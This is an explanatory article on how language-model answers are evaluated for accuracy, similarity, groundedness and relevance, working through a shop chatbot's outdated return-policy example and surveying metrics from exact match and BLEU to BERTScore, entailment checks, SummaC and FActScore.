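# Measuring the accuracy, similarity, grounding and relevance of language model answers

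## Four properties of an answer and two occasions for measuring them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Many kinds of organisations now build products on these models, from shop chatbots to tools that answer questions about a hospital's guidelines, and they need to know how good the answers are. They mainly measure four properties: accuracy (whether the answer is true), similarity (whether it is close to a known good answer), groundedness (whether the supplied documents support it) and relevance (whether it addresses the question). Developers measure these properties both before releasing a product and while customers are using it.

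### How a model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture for Argonne National Laboratory, Jiang (2026) gives the example "The cat sat on the", after which a model might give "mat" a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers, so one good answer does not guarantee that the next will be good.

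The probabilities come from training. A company runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Much factual knowledge ends up in the parameters this way, because it helps predict text such as the word after "The capital of France is". But no step checks facts, and the training text stops at a cutoff date. Jiang gives the example of a user who asks for a script to run a job on Aurora, one of Argonne's supercomputers. A model may write a convincing script for the scheduling programs Cobalt or Slurm, which is wrong because Aurora uses a different one, PBS.

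Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then adds them to the model's input alongside the question. These passages are called the context. RAG does not change the model's parameters, so the answer can draw on both the context and what the model learned in training. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) calls these external and internal knowledge and points out that either can be wrong. The model can also ignore the context. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists this failure as "parametric overreliance", in which the model answers from its parameters instead of the documents it was given.

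Organisations that want a chatbot seldom train the model behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, states that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and gives the example of a company designing a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's AI. The provider is the company that trains a model and serves it to others, and the application developer is the organisation that builds a product on a model it did not train. The developer chooses the documents, the search method and the instructions to the model, while the provider controls the parameters.

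The EU's AI Act uses "provider" more broadly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under their own name, which includes most application developers. The Act has a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a firm that integrates a model into a system, and it calls an organisation that uses a system under its own authority a "deployer". A shop that buys a finished chatbot is therefore a deployer, and the software firm that sold it is a provider.

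### The four properties

Accuracy is whether what an answer states is true, or whether it matches an answer that people have accepted as correct. Similarity is how close an answer is, in wording or meaning, to a reference answer, a good answer that someone wrote or approved beforehand. Groundedness, sometimes called faithfulness, is whether the context supports every claim in the answer. A claim is a single checkable statement. Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. Developers also call a retrieved document relevant if it helps to answer the question.

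A good answer usually has all four properties, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose a shop's chatbot retrieves a page with two sentences on it: "Customers may return headphones within 14 days. The headphones come in black, white and blue." The shop has since extended the limit to 30 days but hasn't updated the page. A customer asks how long the return period for headphones is. The reference answer is "You have 30 days to return headphones."

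| Answer | Accurate? | Similar to the reference? | Grounded? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | No | Slightly, in wording | Yes | Yes |
| "30 days" | Yes | In meaning; less so in wording | No | Yes |
| "The headphones come in black, white and blue" | True, but not the accepted answer | No | Yes | No |
| "You have 14 days to return headphones" | No | Very, in wording | Yes | Yes |

"30 days" is hard to classify. The customer gets the right information, but the shop cannot trace it to any document, and a model that departs from its documents may well be wrong next time. Whether the answer counts as a success depends on the product. In its guide to evaluating RAG systems, Microsoft advises some developers to put groundedness ahead of correctness, for instance when the source material contains false information by design and the system has to reproduce it.

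"14 days" is the more dangerous case, and it is common. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy on which the official answer had changed. They gave models a document supporting the old answer and counted only the questions that the same model had answered correctly without it. A single outdated document turned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers into wrong ones. In a separate comparison of two smaller models, the old document made 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's wrong when the prompt did not tell them to trust it. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The models followed documents with current information in 97 to 100% of trials.

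So the tendency that makes RAG useful also makes its answers less accurate when the documents are out of date. Telling the model to stick to the documents is an obvious way to raise groundedness, but it lowers accuracy in those cases. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark built around outdated information, outdated passages did more harm than having no relevant passage at all.

Microsoft's guide has its own example of a grounded but incorrect answer, in which the context mentions Einstein and quantum mechanics separately and the answer credits Einstein with developing quantum mechanics. By the definition above, that answer is not grounded, because no document supports the connection. Grounding is better checked claim by claim than word by word. A shop's page that mentions headphones, and elsewhere a 60-day limit for sofas, does not support a 60-day limit for headphones, even though every word of the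 answer is on the page.

### What each measurement requires

Similarity requires a reference answer by definition. Accuracy requires a reference answer or another trusted source, such as the shop's current terms of sale or an employee who knows them. Groundedness requires only the context and the answer, and relevance requires only the question and the answer.

Measures of these properties are a standard product feature. Microsoft's list of built-in evaluators for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, has a group for textual similarity. This group includes a Similarity score, which a language model assigns, and F1, BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which compare the words of an answer with those of a reference. A second group, for RAG, includes Groundedness, Relevance and Response Completeness. The inputs follow the pattern just described. According to Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented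 Generation (RAG) evaluators*, Groundedness takes the response, the context and, optionally, the question; Relevance takes the question and the response; and Response Completeness takes the response and the "ground truth", Microsoft's term for a reference answer. Similarity and the word-overlap scores also require a ground truth, according to *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code.

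None of these evaluators is called "accuracy". To check correctness, Microsoft's guide suggests either comparing the answer with a trusted external source or asking a language model whether it is factual, ideally a different model from the one that wrote it. The second method is weak for a question like the one about headphones, because without a reference the model can rely only on its training, which is unlikely to include a policy change that one shop made last month.

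Product names for these measures can also mislead. Microsoft's Relevance evaluator is a grader, a language model that scores another model's answer, in this case from 1 to 5, with 3 as the default pass mark. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* describes the score as covering accuracy and completeness as well as direct relevance. In the sample output, the question is whether Marie Curie was born in Paris, the answer gives Warsaw, and the grader awards a 4, partly because Warsaw is correct. The grader receives no document or reference answer, so it can recognise a famous birthplace from training but would have no basis for preferring 30 days to 14. A high "relevance" score from this tool is therefore poor evidence of accuracy for private or recent information.

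### Before release and after it

Before release, an application developer can assemble a fixed set of questions, have staff write a reference answer to each, run the system on the questions and score its answers. The developer can then measure all four properties, and can rerun the same questions after changing the search method or the model to compare the results.

After release, customers ask questions in wordings that nobody foresaw and on subjects that the test set may have missed, and these questions usually have no known answer. Microsoft divides evaluation into testing on prepared datasets before deployment and automatically scoring a sample of live traffic afterwards. It also recommends rerunning the prepared dataset on a schedule to detect drift, a change in answer quality over time.

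A system that does well in tests before release still needs to be measured in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, so they miss the variety of real use, and that outputs vary even when the input does not. Their report for the US standards institute NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the same problem, that results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

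After release, a developer has no reference answers and so can't measure similarity. Measuring accuracy also takes more work, because a person has to look up the truth case by case. The developer can still measure groundedness and relevance, but the answer "14 days" passes both and would keep passing for as long as the old page stayed in the collection. Rerunning the fixed test helps only if someone keeps the reference answers up to date. If staff wrote them before the shop changed its policy, the test would mark "14 days" right and "30 days" wrong.

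### The figures that express agreement and error

Precision is the share of a system's output that is correct. Recall is the share of the required output that the system produced. Both can be calculated by comparing the words in an answer with the words in a reference. "You have 14 days to return headphones" has seven words, and six of them occur in the seven-word reference "You have 30 days to return headphones", so precision and recall are both 6/7, or 0.86. For the answer "30 days", precision is 2/2, or 1, because both words are in the reference, and recall is 2/7, or 0.29.

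F1 combines the two figures in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low when either figure is low. "30 days" receives an F1 of 0.44, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.64. The wrong sentence receives 0.86, nearly twice the score of the right answer.

The same two ratios apply to claims. Microsoft describes groundedness as the precision side of an answer and completeness as the recall side. If an answer makes four claims and the context supports three, precision is 0.75. If the reference answer contains five facts and the answer covers three, recall is 0.6.

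Sensitivity and specificity describe a grader that passes or fails each answer. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Take 100 answers that both people and a grader have judged:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge good | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| People judge bad | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

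Sensitivity is 72/80, or 0.90, and specificity is 14/20, or 0.70. Sensitivity is the same ratio as recall when good answers are the items to be found. The grader and the people agree on 86 of the 100 answers, only 6 more than if the grader had passed every answer, which would give a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of passes and fails:

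κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, people approve 80% of the answers and the grader passes 78%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22, or 0.668. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), about 0.58. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Ahmed and colleagues report most of these figures for their own study. They used a language model to grade each answer as current, outdated or unclear, and checked it by having two PhD students label 200 answers independently. The students agreed on 152, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.621, which implies that they would have agreed on about 37% by chance. A third person settled the other 48. The grader matched the settled labels 92.5% of the time, with a macro-F1 (the F1 for each label separately, then averaged) of 0.894. On 840 medical answers, the kappa between this grader and a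 second one from a different family of models was 0.93, far higher than the kappa between the students. That figure alone does not show that either grader was right, since two models can make the same mistake. The comparison with people is stronger evidence, although a third person decided the human label for nearly a quarter of the answers.

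## Comparing an answer with a reference, 2002 to 2020

Researchers in machine translation, summarisation and question answering needed automatic scores long before today's chatbots. They had people write good outputs, called references, and then computed how closely a system's output resembled the references. Such a score measures similarity, but developers often read it as a measure of accuracy. This is justified only if correct answers resemble the reference more than wrong answers do.

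### Exact match and token F1

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, relaxed this rule slightly by ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and by accepting a match with any one of several references.

They also reported token F1, the word-level F1 from the previous section, where the wrong answer "You have 14 days to return headphones" scored 0.86 and the right answer "30 days" scored 0.44. Token F1 doesn't depend on word order, so "Flights from New York to Florida" scores a perfect 1 against "Flights from Florida to New York".

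Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on these scores by treating one person's answers as a system's output and other people's answers as the references. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which has an F1 of 0.67. A system that made no more real mistakes than a person could therefore lose nearly a quarter of the marks on exact match.

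### BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR

Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It counts n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, the precision p_n is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the counts so a word in the reference can match only once. Clipping lowers the one-word precision of the answer "days days days days" against the headphones reference from 4/4 to 1/4.

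Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. The wrong answer about headphones has precisions of 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4 and no brevity penalty, so its BLEU score is 0.49. The right answer, "30 days", contains no three-word sequence, so its BLEU score is 0. If BLEU counts only single words and two-word sequences, the right answer still scores only 0.08, because its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7/2). BLEU was meant for whole test sets. There, the software adds up the counts for all sentences before dividing, so a few very short outputs lower the score less. For single sentences, developers use smoothed versions that avoid the zeros.

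ROUGE, which Lin published in 2004 for summaries, puts recall first, because a summary should cover what the reference covers:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Recall is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the answer. Software usually reports an F score that combines the two. The two sentences about flights share the subsequence "Flights from New York", four words out of six, so ROUGE-L gives 0.67 where token F1 gives 1.

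METEOR (2005) also combines precision and recall, but it lets a word match another form of the same word (such as "returning" and "return"), a synonym or a paraphrase. This matching requires a dictionary of synonyms and a table of paraphrases for each language, and METEOR fully supports only five languages.

| Score against "You have 30 days to return headphones" | "You have 14 days to return headphones" (wrong) | "30 days" (right) |
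|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| BLEU, up to two words | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.49 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Apart from exact match, which fails both answers, every score in the table is higher for the wrong answer.

### Embeddings, BERTScore and BLEURT

Word overlap also fails for paraphrases. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

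Embeddings are a way round this. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes for a word or a longer text, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The simplest embedding score computes one vector for the whole answer and one for the whole reference, then takes the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

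BERTScore compares the texts token by token. The language model BERT, or a relative of it, computes a vector for every token from the whole sentence, so "return" gets a different vector in "return the headphones" and "return flight". The software then pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the answer and averages the cosines, which gives recall. Doing the same from the answer's side gives precision. With x for the tokens of the reference and y for those of the answer:

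R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

The matching is greedy, meaning that each token is matched with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token already has a match. "Foreign" can now match "imported", although their spellings are unrelated.

Raw BERTScores overstate how alike two texts are, because even unrelated sentences get fairly high cosine similarities. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average score b of random sentence pairs and offered a rescaled score, (score − b) / (1 − b). One English-to-German translation system scored 0.867 before rescaling and 0.656 after it, which implies that unrelated sentences score about 0.61 on the raw scale.

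Learned scores use human ratings as training data. BLEURT (Sellam and colleagues, 2020) feeds the reference and the answer into BERT together and obtains a single vector v for the pair. A final layer then computes the score, w · v + b. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the scores come close to human ratings. The developers first trained the model on many artificially altered sentences, then on human ratings of translations. Zhang and colleagues object to learned scores because the ratings are expensive and a score trained on one kind of text may do badly on another. For example, a shop that applies BLEURT to answers about its return policy relies on ratings of translated sentences.

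### Changed numbers and negations

BERT learns its vectors by predicting missing words from the words around them. "14" and "30" fit equally well into "within __ days", so their vectors tend to be close. If their cosine is 0.8 and the other six words of the headphones sentence match perfectly, an answer with the wrong deadline has a BERTScore recall of 6.8/7, or 0.97. Even a cosine of 0 would only lower recall to 0.86, because the number is one word in seven.

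BERTScore can give more weight to words that are rare in the references. Zhang and colleagues found that this helped with image captions but not consistently with translations. In a shop's test set, numbers of days may not be rare, so they may not get the extra weight.

Negation causes the same problem, since two sentences can be identical except that one has "can" and the other has "cannot". In one example from the grader instructions in Microsoft's *Evaluation and monitoring metrics for generative AI*, the reference is "Yes, the sky is blue" and the answer is "No, the sky is not blue". The grader should give this answer a 1 or 2 out of 5, but token F1 gives it 0.67.

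Zhang and colleagues documented such errors in their own score, BERTScore. They ranked 560 pairs of a translation and its reference from most to least similar, once by human ratings and once by BERTScore. One pair, in which the translation had "English" where the reference had "the German language", ranked 558th by human ratings and 131st by BERTScore. Another, in which the translation said that Hungary had closed its border on Tuesday night instead of Monday night, ranked 413th by human ratings and 135th by BERTScore. BERTScore can also underrate similarity. A pair with "about 5ft 11in tall" and "about 1,80 metres" ranked 124th by human ratings and 551st by BERTScore.

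They also tested the scores on pairs of questions, only some of which were paraphrases. They measured AUC, the probability that a paraphrase pair scores higher than a non-paraphrase pair; guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary pairs, BLEU reached 0.71 and BERTScore 0.76. On pairs in which swapping words had changed the meaning, as in the flights example, BLEU fell to 0.53 and BERTScore to 0.69. Embeddings therefore detect some changes of meaning that word counts miss, but an AUC of 0.69 is too low to rely on them to catch a particular wrong answer.

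### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers test a score by correlating it with human ratings at two levels. At the system level, they average the score over a test set for each system and check whether it ranks the systems as people do. At the answer level, they check whether the scores for individual answers agree with the human ratings. System-level correlations are usually higher because errors on single answers partly cancel out in an average.

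One common correlation is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the score puts every pair in the same order as the people do, and 0 if it does so for half the pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means the orders match for 70% of pairs.

For translation, metrics agree with human scores much better on whole systems than on single sentences. On a 2018 collection of translations into English from seven languages, BLEU's system-level Pearson correlation with human scores was at least 0.97 for six of the languages. (Pearson's correlation compares the values and not just their order.) The exception was Turkish, at 0.66, with only five systems to compare. For single sentences, BLEU's tau was between 0.15 and 0.42. BERTScore did better, with 0.26 to 0.55, but it still put between 22% and 37% of the pairs in the wrong order.

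Summaries are a harder test, as there are many more good summaries of an article than good translations of a sentence. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles and the summaries that 16 models had written of them. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency corresponds to groundedness, and relevance here means that the summary selects the important content. The automatic scores had 11 references per article to work with, far more than an application developer is likely to have. These are some of the system-level taus with the experts' ratings:

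| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore (F) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

chrF, which dates from 2015, compares short sequences of characters. It did better than BERTScore on all four qualities, so the newer method was no safe choice. For consistency, simply measuring the length of the summaries gave a better ranking than BLEU or BERTScore. With so few models each of these figures is imprecise, but none of them is high enough to replace human ratings.

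Reliable human ratings were hard to obtain. The crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with the experts'. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.41 at first and rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

The summaries in *SummEval* came from models of 2017 to 2019. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on local knowledge from native speakers in Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Two people judged each answer from a handful of more recent open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The reference answers were mostly names and averaged about 20 characters in Czech and Slovak. On text questions, the system-level correlations with human judgments of correctness were 0.73 for BLEU, 0.82 for BERTScore, 0.83 for ROUGE-L, 0.87 for chrF, 0.88 for BLEURT and 0.95 for a grader given the reference. The answer-level correlations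 were lower: 0.48 for ROUGE-L, 0.55 for BLEURT, 0.59 for chrF and 0.79 for the grader.

Libovický and colleagues think the overlap scores did well because so many answers were names, and names spelled alike usually refer to the same thing. Results were worse for questions about photographs, where BERTScore's system-level correlation was −0.27, so it tended to rank worse models higher.

Current models also tend to answer in their own format, even when they have the facts right. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared exact match, F1 and three graders with human judgments of eight models' answers, and both metrics agreed with the human judgments less than any of the graders did. No answer from one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, matched its reference exactly, so they all scored zero on exact match and it was impossible to compute a correlation with the human judgments.

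*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a test whose answers are lists, includes a similar example from a newer model. The question asked for the first five jersey numbers that the Houston Rockets retired. The reference has "Number 23", and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "#23 (Calvin Murphy)", which is correct and more informative but has a token F1 of only 0.4. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also report a score based on ROUGE alone, which they say is cheaper than using a grader but distinguishes less well between answers.

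### Several good answers, and the price of a reference

Adding a second reference fixes only part of the problem in the headphones example. Token F1 takes the best score over all references, so adding "30 days" raises the right answer from 0.44 to 1, but the wrong sentence still scores 0.86 against the first reference. It is also impossible to list every good answer. "Headphones can come back to us for thirty days" is correct but scores only 0.38 with both references in place, while "14 days" now scores 0.50 because it shares the word "days" with "30 days".

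Extra references also cost money. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowd workers $9 an hour and asked them to spend four minutes on up to five questions and answers, or about 12 cents per question in wages. Another answer to an existing question took about 24 seconds and cost about 6 cents. These workers only had to mark a few words in a passage they were given. Harder references also need checking. Libovický and colleagues discarded 22% of the questions they had collected and corrected another 8%.

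Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran used 44 annotators for 9,045 questions, and at least three people examined each question. They discarded 10% of the submissions and corrected 51%, mostly for typing errors and phrasing. They then checked 481 of the finished questions against the sources and found errors in 8 (1.7%). An application developer needs far fewer questions, but an expert in tax law or medicine costs more than $9 an hour.

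Poor references distort the scores. In *SummEval*, the experts also rated the reference summaries, which came from the news sites, and gave them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. The summaries by BART, one of the better models, got 4.18 and 4.25. Many of the references contained links to other articles or consisted of bullet points run together. A model that imitated these references more closely would have scored higher on ROUGE but written worse summaries.

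Reference answers also go out of date. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite an earlier finding that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular test sets had outdated answers. They avoided this problem by putting dates in their questions, for example by asking which branches of a café opened from 2000 to 2024 instead of which branches it has. A shop can't do the same, because its customers want to know the current return period.

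### Where these scores are still useful

The advantages of word overlap are mostly practical. The scores take almost no computation, and BERTScore doesn't take much more. On a single graphics card of the time, Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds with BERTScore and 5.4 seconds with BLEU. The same answer and reference always give the same result if the developer keeps the same software settings and, for BERTScore, the same model. Developers can run everything on their own computers, so no provider can change the measure by updating a model. Microsoft still recommends BLEU and METEOR for translation products, together with graders for fluency and coherence.

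These scores work best when there is little room for different wordings. A developer can often arrange this by asking the system for only a number. Exact match then gives 1 to the correct answer, "30", and 0 to the wrong one, "14". None of the more elaborate scores separated right from wrong this clearly for full sentences. This tests whether the system finds the right policy, but not the wording that customers will see.

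Another good use is regression testing, in which a developer reruns the same questions after every change to the system and looks for a drop in the score. The size of the drop doesn't show how serious the change is. If a new instruction makes the chatbot reply "30 days" instead of the full sentence, F1 falls from 1 to 0.44, but customers still get the right answer. If an outdated page gets into the collection and the full sentence now gives the wrong period, 14 days, F1 falls only to 0.86. A developer who investigates only the largest drops would miss this error, so it makes sense to compare the numbers and dates in the answers separately.

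Overlap scores can also reduce the number of comparisons a grader has to make. To mark a list, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran first use ROUGE-1 to pair the items in the answer with those in the reference so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A grader then decides whether the two items in each pair match. For two lists of ten items, this takes 10 calls to the grader, while comparing every answer item with every reference item would take 100.

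## Checking an answer against its source, 2020 to 2024

The scores in the previous section compare an answer with a reference, so they can't show whether the model invented something that isn't in its source. From 2020 on, researchers worked on methods that measure groundedness by comparing the answer with its source.

### Fluent summaries that did not match the article

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had four models summarise 500 BBC articles in one sentence each. Three annotators marked every phrase that the article did not support. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked. Most of the marked content was extra information, and over 90% of these additions were false. Between 17% and 20% of the summaries misrepresented something in the article.

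Such summaries could still do well on ROUGE. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets the party, the first name and the event wrong. The summary scored 0.46 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 0.38 average of the best model in the study.

The high error rate is partly due to the dataset. About 77% of the BBC's own one-sentence summaries contained unsupported material, because journalists add background, and the models had learned from such summaries. An earlier study cited in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) found unsupported content in 25% of other news summaries.

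### Entailment models and SummaC

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise "Customers may return headphones within 14 days" implies "Customers may return headphones on the seventh day". The same premise contradicts "Customers may never return headphones", and it neither implies nor contradicts "The shop pays the postage". To check groundedness, a developer uses the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis.

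Maynez and colleagues compared several scores with annotators' judgments of whether a summary was faithful to its article. Entailment had the highest rank correlation with those judgments, at 0.43, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.19 for BERTScore. However, an article always implies its own first sentence, so a system can pass every entailment check by copying that sentence, even when it is a poor summary.

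Entailment models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences, and Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed earlier failures on giving them whole articles. In their example, a model put the probability that an article implied a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. SummaC instead tests every sentence of the summary against every sentence of the article:

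| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest probability E in each column and averages these over the N sentences of the summary:

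score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here the score is 0.67, and it would be 0.985 without the third sentence. Averaging is a weakness in longer answers, because nine sentences at 0.99 and one at 0.04 still give 0.90. Using the lowest value instead would expose the bad sentence, but it would also cause more false alarms.

Laban and colleagues tested SummaC on six collections of human-labelled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a checker that passes every summary scores 50%. The simple version scored 72.1%. A second version, which learns to use all the numbers in a column instead of only the highest, scored 74.4%. An entailment model applied to whole articles scored 61.3%.

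The gain from splitting texts into sentences depended heavily on the entailment model. With a model trained on one general dataset, comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on factual corrections to Wikipedia, both methods scored 72.1%.

### Question-based checks and the TRUE comparison

Another approach turns the answer into questions. Given "You have 14 days to return headphones", the software picks out "14 days" and generates a question that it answers, such as "How long do customers have to return headphones?" It then answers the question from the source and compares the result with "14 days". It does the same for other phrases and averages the scores. Generating the questions from the source instead would test how much of the source the answer covers.

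The question-based check that Maynez and colleagues tried had a correlation of only 0.04 with human judgments. For one faulty summary about a coal mine collapse, the software generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed. The answer, "coal", matched the article, so the question did not reveal the fault.

Later versions did much better. *TRUE* (2022) compared 12 scores on 11 datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, factual claims and paraphrases. For every text, people had judged whether it was consistent with its source, and *TRUE* reduced their labels to yes or no. The measure was AUC, here the probability that a consistent text scores higher than an inconsistent one. These are averages over nine of the datasets, without two that overlapped with SummaC's training data:

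| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of the three best methods | 0.860 |
| Entailment model with 11 billion parameters, whole texts | 0.815 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.814 |
| Q², a question-based check | 0.807 |
| BERTScore | 0.714 |
| BLEURT | 0.714 |
| Token F1 | 0.638 |

Combining the methods helped because they made different mistakes. All three of the best methods did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens, and many documents in a RAG system are longer than that. Some of the methods' apparent errors were annotators' mistakes. Among 80 texts where all three methods disagreed with the human label, the label was wrong in 35, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

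Question-based checks are also slow. In a speed test by Laban and colleagues, they handled 20 to 40 documents a minute, while SummaC handled about 430.

### The human standard

All these comparisons depend on what people count as support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s meets the standard for a source P if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The source need not contain the statement word for word. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, because a reader can work out his age from the two dates.

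Raters first see the answer without the source and decide whether they understand it. For a chatbot, they also see the earlier conversation, so they can tell who "he" is in "he was 25 years old". They see the source only if the answer is clear, and then decide whether the source supports all of the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because raters might otherwise use it to fill gaps in a vague answer.

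Five people rated each item, and any two of them agreed on whether the document supported it in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. The standard also detected a difference that the researchers had created on purpose by having some models answer questions without seeing the document. Raters found support for 22% to 25% of the understandable answers from these models, compared with 87% to 88% for similar models that saw the document. But this kind of rating is slow. Even experienced raters needed over four minutes for a news summary and over a minute for a chatbot's answer.

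### FActScore and the supported share

AIS gives a whole answer a single yes or no, which is harsh on a long answer with one small mistake. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed counting claims instead. They split an answer into short statements with one piece of information each, check each statement against a chosen source such as Wikipedia, and report the share that the source supports:

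f(y) = claims in answer y that the source supports / all claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f over all its responses except those in which it declined to answer. The Ragas faithfulness score, which many developers of RAG systems use, is the same kind of ratio, with the retrieved context as the source.

Take the shop's page from the first section, which still gives 14 days as the return period for headphones and lists black, white and blue as the colours. A customer asks about the headphones and the chatbot replies: "You have 14 days to return them. They come in black and white, and we pay the return postage." Suppose that the return period is now 30 days and that customers pay the postage. The reply contains four claims:

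| Claim | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have 14 days to return the headphones | Yes | No |
| The headphones come in black | Yes | Yes |
| The headphones come in white | Yes | Yes |
| The shop pays the return postage | No | No |

The supported share is 3/4, or 0.75, while only 2/4 of the claims are true.

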